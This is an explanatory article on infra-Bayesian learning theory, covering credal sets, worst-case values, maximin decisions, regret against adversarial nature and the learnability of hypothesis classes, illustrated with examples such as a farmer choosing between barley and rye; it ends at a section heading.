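# Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: learning with convex sets of environments

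## Why a learning agent needs incomplete hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began it in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory, each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified, and the agent then prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act, observe the result and try to collect reward.

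### Agents, environments and regret

In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite list, receives an observation and collects a reward, a number that depends on what it did and saw. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the agent's action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the agent's expected total reward.

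The simplest environments are bandits. In a bandit, the probability of each observation depends only on the action in that round, as if the agent were choosing which slot machine to play. A Markov decision process adds a state, such as a robot's position. The agent sees the state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

Regret is the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy for an environment and that of the agent's policy. Suppose one machine pays a dollar 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, the best policy earns $600 on average and a policy that alternates between the machines earns $550, so its regret is $50. An agent that does not know which machine is better must accept some regret while it finds out. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi,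 2023) explains that a simple strategy is enough for bandits. The agent plays the machine with the best average so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. Its average regret per round then goes to zero as its lifetime grows, whichever bandit it faces. Similar results hold for many environments with states, provided the agent can recover from its mistakes.

A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, which is a list of environments with a positive weight on each. It predicts with the weighted average

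ξ(h) = Σ w(μ) · μ(h),

where μ(h) is the probability that environment μ gives to the observations in history h, and w(μ) is its weight. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h) for every μ on the list. Say the true environment is there with a weight of one in a million. The average then gives the actual observations at least a millionth of the probability that the true environment gives them. In units of information the agent loses at most about 20 bits to its initial ignorance, over its whole lifetime. Persistent bad predictions would cost more than that, so they have to stop.

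### When no hypothesis is true

The argument works only if the true environment is on the list, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of what happens without it. A learner assumes that it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After n flips with k heads, it uses Laplace's formula to give the next head a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles near one half, which is wrong but harmless. Now let the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at two thirds, just as eight tails begin. At the end of every later run it again favours the side that is about to stop coming up, and it stays wrong for longer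 each time.

An agent in the real world cannot keep adding hypotheses to its list until the truth is on it, even though one could add the doubling pattern. One reason is that the agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. The other reason is self-reference. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy pointed out that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own next action, because the agent may read the prediction and do the opposite. The same problem arises in any world that contains someone who predicts the agent, because a perfect model of the predictor would give the agent a perfect model of itself.

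A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a function on graphs. Under the first, it returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and under the second, the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner who may choose the graph can tell them apart with one query by submitting a graph in which every point is connected to every other. Someone replied in the same thread that the example was valid but contrived. They found it implausible that a list of hypotheses could be practical for people to write down, feasible for an agent to learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right to me, though it is a judgment of plausibility and not a theorem.

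### The even bits

The standard example of a world where complete hypotheses fail is a sequence of bits in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, remarked that any child would soon predict the even bits perfectly. A learner whose hypotheses must give a computable probability to every bit has no true hypothesis here, because each hypothesis includes a forecast of the odd bits. If its only hypotheses are coins of various biases, and half the odd bits are ones, it will forever give each even bit a probability near one half.

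Hutter asked whether Solomonoff induction does better. This is an idealised Bayesian predictor that no computer can run, whose hypotheses are all the programs that can generate bits, possibly at random. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. The list includes the false but seemingly adequate hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin flips and the even bits copy them. A rival that predicts the odd bits better than a coin can beat it despite some errors on the even bits, because Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis on all the bits together. Matolcsi imagines odd bits that spell out a warning in Morse code that a coming even bit will break the copying rule. Hypotheses that predict both the message and the exception gain weight with every letter.

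Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that such tricks eventually fail against the normalised version of the predictor. Some programs stall without printing another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and the normalised version rescales them to add up to one. Its probability for the correct bit tends to 1 wherever a computable rule determines that bit, whatever the other bits are. Without the rescaling, convergence can fail even for bits that only repeat an earlier bit.

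The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished theorem that its discoverers had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of that theorem. Their own proof uses a two-player game. It covers slightly fewer patterns but gives the first rates of convergence. The error probabilities on the even bits tend to zero, and the sum of their squares is finite. The sum of the probabilities themselves can be infinite, though it may grow very slowly. A predictor that guesses at random according to its own forecasts can therefore expect to make infinitely many mistakes, at longer and longer intervals. Any computable random process generates a sequence that causes this with probability zero.

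Lattimore and colleagues left the noisy case open. In this case, each even bit is 0 with probability 90 per cent, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. The open question is whether the forecast for the even bits converges to 90 per cent. Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that it does for a modified predictor, and stated that the question remains open for the ordinary one. The modified predictor uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what randomised programs will output, including programs that consult the device. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction.

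This device lets the predictor appear inside its own hypotheses, which makes the proof short. One hypothesis follows the known rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. It has the same loss as the predictor on every odd bit, so their total losses can differ only because of the even bits. The inequality for ξ above limits that difference for all time. For a rule without noise, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most the length of the rule's description in bits, plus a constant. Kusum's construction also qualifies the argument from self-reference, since it puts a predictor among its own hypotheses, though it uses a device that no ordinary computer can provide.

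These theorems are reassuring about predictors that mix over all programs, but they offer little to an agent with a list of hypotheses it can compute with, and they concern sequences that do not react to the learner. Matolcsi complains that learning about every second bit should not take a hard theorem. The direct remedy is to admit the rule itself as a hypothesis, which says that each even bit repeats the one before and the odd bits may be anything. No single distribution can express this. Averaging over all the distributions that obey the rule gives another distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called the resulting commitment a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis keeps the whole set of distributions without weighting them. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian,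 after Frank Knight.

### A bet that no single distribution declines

Gelb's thought experiment, "Dutch-booking Bayesians", extends the point from prediction to action. (A Dutch book is a series of bets that look fair but lose money.) There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega knows the answers, can predict how its opponent would reply to each question, and chooses which one to ask. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse, and wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of one half, so he expects to gain five cents and accepts. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His actual expected return is ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Changing his probabilities wouldn't help, because one of the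 two answers to any question has a probability of at least one half, so any distribution he holds fixed while comparing his options recommends some bet. He could avoid the loss by believing that the true answer depends on the one he gives, but that would be an odd belief. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that contains every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. For each betting plan, some member of the set yields the loss of 47.5 cents, while refusing yields zero under all of them, so she refuses. With that set as her only hypothesis, she would also refuse if Omega chose questions by tossing a coin, and would miss an expected gain of five cents a round.

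### Where the framework came from

The theory grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave in environments they do not know in advance. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, had already treated partial descriptions as convex sets of distributions, but only for prediction. Appel set out to write a short summary of this work and found that the details did not work. Five months later, Appel and Kosoy published a sequence of posts, of which *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) is the first. They credit Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with working out the proofs and writing the text. They now send newcomers to Gelb's series because the 2020 notation is obsolete.

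The use of sets of probabilities predates infra-Bayesianism. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trace it to Isaac Levi's 1980 work and Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability. The decision rule has a precedent in economics. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, under which an agent chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over a set of priors is highest. According to adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, Kosoy and Appel found Walley's work only after finishing most of their own. Kosoy, who had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability at the start, told AXRP that the main novelty was connecting it to reinforcement learning theory.

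## What an infra-Bayesian hypothesis says

An agent like Ingrid, whose hypothesis is a set of distributions, needs a way to value an action and a test of whether the hypothesis fits the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines both in the form that most later results use.

### Credal sets and worst-case values

A credal set is a nonempty, convex and closed set of probability distributions over some range of outcomes. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit the name to Isaac Levi.

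In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. For someone who knows nothing else about the urn, the credal set contains every probability of drawing red from 0 to 1. If they learn that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to ¼. A credal set can have a single member, so ordinary probability is a special case.

Let f be a function that gives the reward for each outcome. Its worst-case value over a credal set Ψ is the lowest expected reward that any member of the set produces:

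E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

After the news about the urn, a ticket that pays $1 for a black ball has a worst-case value of 75 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 for a red ball has a worst-case value of zero. Someone who holds both tickets always gets $1, which is more than the sum of the two values. The distribution that is worst for one ticket is best for the other, so the two worst cases can't occur together. Under a single distribution, the value of holding both tickets always equals the sum of their separate values.

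### Hypotheses and the environments that fit them

A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) over observations to each action a. Kosoy and Pathak describe each round as a game. The agent picks an action a, and an imagined opponent, nature, picks any distribution in M(a). An observation o is then drawn from that distribution. The agent sees o but not the distribution, and collects the reward r(a, o). It knows the function r from the start.

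An environment is consistent with M if, after every history and for every action a, its distribution for the next observation belongs to M(a). M is then a true hypothesis about that environment. The distribution for a given action can change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done and seen so far. The theory fixes the agent's policy first and then looks for the consistent environment in which that policy does worst, so the worst case can depend on how the agent would react to any history. If the policy involves coin tosses, the worst case can depend on their odds but not on how future tosses will land.

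This opponent need not be a real agent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) describes the adversary as mainly a metaphor for features of the real world that are difficult or impossible to model explicitly.

The worst-case value of an action under M is the lowest expected reward over its credal set,

f^M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)],

and the maximin value of M is the highest of these numbers over all actions. An agent that knew M to be true, and nothing more, could secure the maximin value in every round by repeating the action that attains it.

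### Two crops

Suppose a farmer chooses each year between barley and rye. The harvest is poor, fair or good, and brings in nothing, $6,000 or $10,000 respectively. Under the farmer's hypothesis M, the probability of a poor barley harvest is at most 20 per cent, and there is no other limit on barley. For rye, M requires only that poor and good harvests be equally likely, so the probability of a poor harvest could be anything from zero to 50 per cent.

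The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. The barley set is the part of the triangle where the probability of a poor harvest is low enough, and it has four corners. The rye set is a line segment with two ends. Expected income is a linear function of the probabilities, so its minimum over each set is at a corner or an end, and the farmer only has to check six distributions.

| Crop | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected income |
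|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | $4,800 |
| Barley | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | $8,000 |
| Barley | 0 | 1 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Barley | 0 | 0 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Rye | 0 | 1 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Rye | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $5,000 |

Barley has a worst-case value of $4,800 and rye one of $5,000, so rye is the maximin action and the maximin value of M is $5,000. This may be surprising, since M limits the risk of a poor harvest much more tightly for barley. But the condition on rye requires any chance of a poor harvest to be matched by an equal chance of a good one, while no such condition protects barley against a run of mediocre years. An agent that chose by best-case value would plant barley.

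Tossing a coin to choose the crop would not help. Nature responds to the crop the farmer actually plants, so a fifty-fifty policy guarantees only the average of the two crops' values, $4,900.

Many environments are consistent with M. Rye could give a fair harvest every year until the farmer has planted it three times in a row, and after that vary at random between poor and good. Barley could do well for a decade and then start to fail one year in five. M excludes an environment in which barley fails 30 per cent of the time after a good harvest and 10 per cent otherwise, even if the long-run failure rate stays below 20 per cent, because the limit applies after every history.

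This makes M testable even though M leaves much open. In any environment consistent with M, the chance of 35 or more poor harvests in 100 plantings of barley is less than one in a thousand, however the environment times them.

### Why the sets are closed and convex

Assuming that the set is convex makes no difference to an agent that judges actions by the worst case, because adding every weighted average of the set's members, which gives its convex hull, leaves every worst-case value unchanged. Suppose a set contains μ₁ and μ₂ but not their average. The expected reward under the average is the average of the two expected rewards, so it can't be lower than both. The same holds for any weighted average of any number of members.

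Adding the boundary is also harmless. If M required the probability of a poor barley harvest to be strictly below 20 per cent, the farmer's expected income could get arbitrarily close to $4,800 without reaching it. Closing the set adds the distribution that gives exactly $4,800, so the lower limit stays the same but becomes a minimum.

The closed convex hull is also the largest set with the same worst-case values, because any distribution outside it gives a lower expected reward than every member for some choice of rewards. Two different credal sets therefore have different worst-case values for some choice of rewards, so they represent different beliefs.

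Convexity also fits the picture of nature as a player. If nature may use either of two distributions, it may toss a hidden coin to decide between them, and the agent then faces their average. This argument assumes that nature can choose again in each round. If a coin's probability of heads is instead fixed forever at either 25 or 75 per cent, a set of distributions for one toss can't express that.

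### Several true hypotheses at once

A hypothesis N refines M if N(a) is contained in M(a) for every action a. Suppose the farmer's neighbour accepts the farmer's hypothesis M and adds that barley fails at most 10 per cent of the time. The neighbour's hypothesis refines M and gives barley a worst-case value of 0.9 × $6,000, or $5,400, so barley replaces rye as the maximin action. Refinement never lowers an action's worst-case value, because the minimum is taken over a subset of the same distributions.

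Every environment consistent with the neighbour's hypothesis is also consistent with the farmer's. If barley fails 5 per cent of the time, both hypotheses are true. On a Bayesian agent's list, two environments that assign different probabilities cannot both be right. Appel and Kosoy describe the asymmetry between the farmer's and neighbour's hypotheses in terms of mimicry, since a larger credal set can produce any distribution that a smaller set inside it can. Observations can therefore rule out the neighbour's hypothesis without ruling out the farmer's, but not the reverse.

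Two hypotheses can both be true without either implying the other. Suppose one hypothesis limits poor barley harvests to 10 per cent, and another puts good barley harvests at 50 per cent or more. The first guarantees $5,400 from barley, and the second guarantees $5,000, because the worst distribution it allows is half poor and half good harvests. If both are true, the worst remaining distribution has 10 per cent poor, 40 per cent fair and 50 per cent good harvests, which is worth $7,400. An agent whose hypothesis class contains the two claims but not their combination has no hypothesis that guarantees $7,400.

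The least specific hypothesis is the vacuous one, which allows every distribution after every action. Every environment is consistent with it, and every other hypothesis refines it. Its maximin value is the highest payoff the agent can get if each action leads to its worst possible observation. For the farmer this is zero, but it would be $3,000 if the farmer could also lease out the field for a guaranteed $3,000.

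An agent can ensure that its hypothesis class always contains a true hypothesis by adding the vacuous one. This weak form of realizability guarantees little by itself, because a useful guarantee requires a true hypothesis whose maximin value is well above that of the vacuous one. Appel and Kosoy argue that, in a rich environment, such hypotheses can be much easier to specify and learn than a full model. In one of their examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to model fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but modeling the people around it requires a set of distributions, partly because they react to what the robot did before.

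### States the agent can see

The farmer's credal sets depend only on the crop. The rule about the even bits needs a little memory, because the permitted distributions depend on the last bit and on whether the next position is odd or even. A hypothesis can express this rule by assigning a credal set to each pair of state and action. Before an odd bit, the set contains every distribution, and before an even bit, it contains only the one that assigns probability 1 to repeating the last bit.

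*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* applies this construction to tiger conservation in Sumatra. ("Supra" means that the agent minimises the highest expected loss, while "infra" refers to the same theory in terms of rewards.) Each year a conservation group either manages a tiger population or does nothing. A managed population has a 6 per cent chance of dying out that year. For an unmanaged one, the chance depends on how well its subpopulations are connected, which is difficult to measure and changes over time. The estimate is 20 per cent at 25 per cent connectivity and 8 per cent at 50 per cent connectivity, so the hypothesis allows any probability from 8 to 20 per cent, which can differ from year to year. The chance of surviving ten years is therefore about 54 per cent for a managed population and between 11 and 43 per cent for an unmanaged one.

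The same work shows how an interval like this can arise from a complete model that is too large to use. An ordinary Markov decision process might have separate states for a well-connected and a poorly connected population, with extinction probabilities of 8 and 20 per cent. An agent that merges the two states can't tell which probability applies. It takes the closed convex hull of the next-state distributions of all the states it has merged, and expresses the result in terms of the new, coarser states. Here that gives the interval from 8 to 20 per cent. The complete model satisfies the coarser hypothesis by construction, so any bound on a policy's loss under the hypothesis also holds in the complete model. However, the hypothesis also allows nature to switch between the merged states in ways the real system never would.

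### States the agent cannot see

In many problems the agent sees only part of the state. The classical model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes at random and determines what the agent observes. A crisp infra-POMDP has the same parts, but uses a credal set instead of a single distribution for the initial state, and another for the next state after each combination of state and action. Nature picks a distribution from the first set at the start and from the relevant set at every later step, and its picks can depend on all the states and actions so far. Each way of picking defines an environment for the agent.

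Hidden states let a hypothesis express that something is unknown but fixed. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups. In each of ten rounds the agent lifts one cup and wins $1 if the coin is there. The agent is guaranteed no winnings under a hypothesis without states that allows either cup to be empty in any round. Now let the hidden state be the coin's position, let the initial credal set contain every distribution over the two positions, and let the coin stay where it is. An agent that starts with the left cup and switches if it finds nothing wins at least $9. If it instead picks the first cup at random with equal probability, its expected winnings are $9.50 wherever the coin is. Randomising helps here, unlike in the farmer's case, because nature must place the coin before the agent randomises.

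The forum literature usually defines a hypothesis as a law, which assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over whole histories of what the agent does and sees. Any collection of environments defines a law that assigns each policy the closed convex hull of the distributions it produces by interacting with each environment. According to *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, every law of this kind comes from some infra-POMDP, and every infra-POMDP gives rise to such a law. The proof uses a hidden state that pairs one of the environments with the history so far. Nature picks the environment at the start, and ordinary probabilities govern everything after that. A single initial choice can therefore represent all of nature's later freedom if the hidden state is rich enough. Some laws don't come from any process whose state the agent can see.

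"Crisp" means that every set contains only ordinary probability distributions. The general theory is less restrictive. Aryal and colleagues use sets whose members also carry a scale factor and an added constant, which the agent needs to update consistently. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the credal sets with broader objects called supracontributions to treat puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice.

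### Two levels of uncertainty

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't know which distribution nature will pick from a credal set, and it plans for the worst case without assigning weights to the distributions. It also doesn't know which hypotheses in its class are true, and it learns about them from what it observes, with or without a prior over the hypotheses.

Kosoy illustrates the division with a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. In a simplified version, residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, and so is the expected traffic on the crossing road. These two numbers identify the hypothesis, and the city can learn about them over time. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights, and it can change abruptly.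 The credal set allows any split that adds up to the right total. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic takes whichever route has the longer expected wait, so the city shouldn't favour one route because it was busy last week.

The farmer's decision can depend on whether an uncertainty is between hypotheses or within one. Suppose barley fails either at most 10 per cent of the time or at most 50 per cent of the time, with worst-case values of $5,400 and $3,000, while rye still guarantees $5,000. If the farmer treats these as two hypotheses with prior weights of 90 and 10 per cent, barley is worth 0.9 × $5,400 + 0.1 × $3,000, or $5,160, and the farmer plants it. If the farmer puts both possibilities into one credal set, barley is worth only its value in the worse case, $3,000, and the farmer plants rye. Aryal and colleagues build their agent's beliefs from these two operations, a weighted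 "classical mixture" and an unweighted "Knightian mixture", and allow either to contain the other.

The difference grows over many rounds. With two hypotheses, a farmer who never tries barley earns less than the better hypothesis guarantees if it is true. This shortfall, called regret, gives the farmer a reason to experiment. With one merged set, the guarantee is only $5,000 a year, which rye always delivers, so the farmer has no such reason. Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. One pays out with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, the other with a probability between 40 and 80 per cent, and an unknown mechanism resets both in every round. Their agent always plays the second machine, even if the first pays more often for a long time. They consider this correct, because the mechanism could lower the first machine's odds once the agent switches. If the first machine's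 better odds were in fact fixed, the agent would be giving up money for as long as it played. Whoever writes the hypotheses therefore has to decide which uncertainties the agent can reduce by learning.

An agent can put weights on hypotheses even though it refuses to put any on the distributions inside them. The weights are better understood as how much the agent cares about doing well under each hypothesis, with less weight on complicated ones, which take longer to learn. They can't be probabilities that each hypothesis is true, because several can be true together and the vacuous one always is. One way to get the weights is to start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that are too complex to compute with, then assign each description's weight to a simpler hypothesis that it satisfies. An agent can also do without a prior. Appel and Kosoy ask for a single algorithm that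 does well under every hypothesis in the class.

The agent may still not learn the full credal sets. If nature never uses part of its freedom, the agent can't tell from the data that the freedom exists. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this does no harm, since the agent doesn't need to learn about possibilities that nature never uses.

### Known balls and unknown sets

Planning against a set of distributions is already established in reinforcement learning. A robust Markov decision process assigns a set of next-state distributions to each state and action, and evaluates policies by the worst case. A single such process has the same form as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with visible states. They differ in where the sets come from and what the agent knows about them.

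According to Appel and Kosoy, most work on learning in robust processes assumes that each set is a ball, meaning all the distributions within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains by interacting with the process at the centre. The typical application is a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to work in a slightly different physical environment. The simulator must be accurate enough for the ball around it to contain the real environment. An infra-Bayesian agent learns from the real environment, without a simulator, and has to find out which sets apply.

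The shape of the sets also matters. The rye hypothesis requires poor and good harvests to be equally likely but allows any probability of a fair one. A ball around a central estimate would also include distributions in which good harvests are slightly more likely than poor ones, and unless it were very large, it would exclude some distributions that the hypothesis allows. A ball is therefore a better fit for someone with a nearly correct model of everything than for someone who, as in the rye example, knows one thing exactly and nothing about the rest.

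Some earlier work comes closer to the infra-Bayesian setting. Appel and Kosoy cite one study in which the agent learns from the actual robust process, but each set is either a single distribution or known in advance. Kosoy and Pathak compare their setting with research on smoothed adversaries, who may not put too much probability on any one outcome. With ten outcomes, for example, the rule might cap each outcome's probability at 20 per cent. The distributions that obey such a rule form a credal set, but the learner is told the rule at the start, whereas in the infra-Bayesian setting it knows only a class of possible rules.

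## Regret and learnability against the worst case

An agent that starts with a class of possible hypotheses needs one standard of success that covers all of them. Appel and Kosoy use regret, as in ordinary learning theory, but let nature choose the environment. Suppose the agent follows a policy π for T rounds, with every reward between 0 and 1. Its regret against a hypothesis M is

Reg(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of ( T · max_a f^M(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] ),

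where the expectation is over the histories that π and the environment θ produce together. The first term is what an agent that knew M could secure over the T rounds. The second is what this agent earns in θ. The maximum picks out the consistent environment in which π falls furthest short.

This regret is never negative, because nature can always respond to each action with the worst distribution for that action, and then no policy earns more than the maximin value per round. The agent may earn more than this in a less adverse environment, but the extra reward does not lower its regret.

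A farmer who plants rye every year has no regret against the farmer's own hypothesis, which guarantees $5,000 from rye and less from barley. Under the neighbour's hypothesis, barley guarantees $5,400, so the same policy can fall short of that guarantee by $400 a year, or $16,000 over 40 years. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class gets, on average, at least roughly the highest maximin value among the true ones. It therefore benefits when the environment isn't hostile, to the extent that some hypothesis in the class describes how the environment is better than the worst case.

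### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

Work on learning against an adversary usually uses a more demanding benchmark, the most that any single policy would have earned against the same opponent moves. Learners can match this benchmark in the long run in bandits with few actions, but generally not when the agent acts over episodes of many steps.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved this for games in which a hidden opponent influences both the next state and the reward. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each. Their hard case resembles a combination lock. At each step the learner sees a bit and chooses between two actions, and a secret string of H bits determines which action is right. The secret stays the same in every episode, but the opponent also draws fresh random bits each time, so that right and wrong actions both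 lead to what looks like a coin toss. Only the reward at the end is informative, and the learner gets the high reward only if every action was right. Finding the secret is then as hard as finding the one good slot machine among 2^H. Every learner has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

min( √(2^H · K), K ).

With 30 steps per episode, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of the order of a billion.

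Comparing a learner with the best policy in hindsight can give it high regret even if it made no mistake. In a game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), both players choose a bit at each of the H steps in an episode, and the learner wins a reward of 1 if their final bits match. The opponent chooses its bits by fair coin tosses, which no learner can predict, so every learner wins half the episodes on average. But a policy chosen in hindsight can react to the opponent's earlier bits. If there are fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, then on average more than half of them have a sequence of earlier bits that occurs in no other episode. The policy can use this sequence to identify the episode and match its final bit, so it wins all of these episodes and at least half of the rest. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least a quarter of the number of episodes.

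Tian and colleagues therefore compare the learner's reward with the minimax value of the game, which is the most the learner can secure against the worst opponent. In the lock game, the opponent could have changed the secret in every episode, so the minimax value is computed without assuming that the learner gets the high reward. Appel and Kosoy cite the exponential lower bound as their reason for using the maximin value.

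Some yardsticks fall in between. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced one, the empirical Nash value, which is what the learner could secure against an opponent restricted to the policies it actually used. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors alternates between rock and paper, and a win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. The yardsticks then differ as follows.

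| Yardstick | Value per round |
|---|---|
| Best single throw in hindsight (paper) | 0.75 |
| Empirical Nash value: best random mixture if the opponent may use only rock and paper | 0.67 |
| Minimax value: best random mixture against any opponent | 0.50 |
| Maximin value of the vacuous hypothesis | 0 |

The last value is zero because nature responds to the throw the agent actually makes, so randomising doesn't help. An infra-Bayesian agent can recover some of the difference through its other hypotheses. If its class includes the hypothesis that the opponent never plays scissors, paper guarantees ½. A hypothesis that conditions on the last round could describe the alternation exactly, which would guarantee a win every round.

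*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, makes a direct comparison with infra-Bayesianism. Appel and Kosoy allow a stronger adversary, which can respond to the realised action, but measure regret against a weaker benchmark. The paper also proves that a learner can keep its total shortfall from the empirical Nash value to the order of √K against any opponent that can't see the learner's current action. A learner in such games can therefore meet a more demanding benchmark than the maximin value, although the algorithm in the proof takes exponential time and memory.

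### What it means for a class to be learnable

Forum work on infra-Bayesianism usually replaces the fixed number of rounds with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward in round t, counting from zero, has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. The weights add up to 1, so the discounted total is between 0 and 1 if each reward is. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds roughly to a lifetime of 100 rounds, and the lifetime grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The discounted regret Reg_γ(π, M) is the highest worst-case total that any policy achieves under M, minus π's worst-case total under M.

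A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π_γ for each discount factor, such that for every M in the class

Reg_γ(π_γ, M) → 0 as γ → 1.

The policy may depend on the agent's expected lifetime but not on which hypothesis is true. Convergence can be very slow, and its speed may vary from one hypothesis to another. A stricter definition of learnability requires total regret to stay below T raised to a fixed exponent less than 1.

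An infinite list of hypotheses is learnable if every finite part of it is. For each n, take a family of policies that learns the first n hypotheses. Because there are finitely many of these hypotheses, there is a threshold discount factor above which the regret against each is below 1/n. An agent with discount factor γ chooses the largest n, up to 1/(1 − γ), whose threshold is below γ, and follows the policy for γ from the nth family. The upper limit ensures that a largest n exists. As γ approaches 1, n grows without limit, so any given hypothesis is eventually among the first n, and the regret against it tends to zero because it is below 1/n. The argument uses only the regrets, so it applies to infra-Bayesian hypotheses as well as ordinary environments.

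### Every class of infra-bandits is learnable

The farmer's hypothesis is an infra-bandit, which assigns one credal set to each of finitely many actions and has no states. The simple strategy for ordinary bandits also learns every class of such hypotheses. The agent plays the action with the best average so far, except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it tries the actions in rotation. It runs 100 of these experiments in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million, so they become rarer but never stop.

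Let M be a true hypothesis with maximin value v, and let a* be an action that attains v. Each time the agent plays a*, its expected reward is at least v whatever happened before, because M constrains nature after every history. Random variation roughly averages out over many plays, so for any small ε, the average reward of a* almost certainly stays above v − ε once the agent has played it often enough. The experiments guarantee enough plays within an initial period whose length doesn't depend on T.

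After this period, the agent prefers another action b only while the average for b is at least as high as the average for a*, and so above v − ε. Just before the agent plays b by preference for the last time, b's average reward is therefore at least v − ε. That last play can reduce the total by at most 1 relative to v − ε, and so can each later experiment with b. Summed over all actions, the agent's reward is at least (v − ε)T, minus one for each action, each experiment and each round of the initial period. These deductions, divided by T, go to zero as T grows. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, average regret goes to zero too. The discounted result follows because a discounted total is a weighted average of the average rewards over all horizons, with almost all the weight on long horizons when γ is close to 1.

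Nature cannot exploit this policy by making a bad action look good at first, because the farmer's earlier gains offset every loss that nature causes this way. Suppose the farmer knows from experience that rye brings in $5,000 a year, and nature provides 50 excellent barley harvests at $10,000 each. Nature then switches to the worst that M allows, an average of $4,800. The farmer sticks with barley for another 1,250 plantings before its average falls to $5,000. Over those plantings the farmer loses $250,000 compared with rye, which equals the extra $250,000 earned from the first 50.

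The same policy can do very badly compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose an opponent knows the policy and always puts a dollar in whichever of two slot machines the agent isn't about to play. The agent never earns anything, although one of the machines held the dollar in at least half of the rounds. Yet its regret against every true hypothesis is zero. Each machine is sometimes certain to pay nothing, so no true hypothesis guarantees a positive reward from either, and the theorem guarantees no more than the true hypotheses do.

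The policy also never uses the hypotheses. It doesn't need them when there are few actions, because it can try each action many times. Hypotheses help with learning when there are too many actions to try, for instance when a single "action" is a complete policy for an episode of many steps.

### Hidden states and the way back

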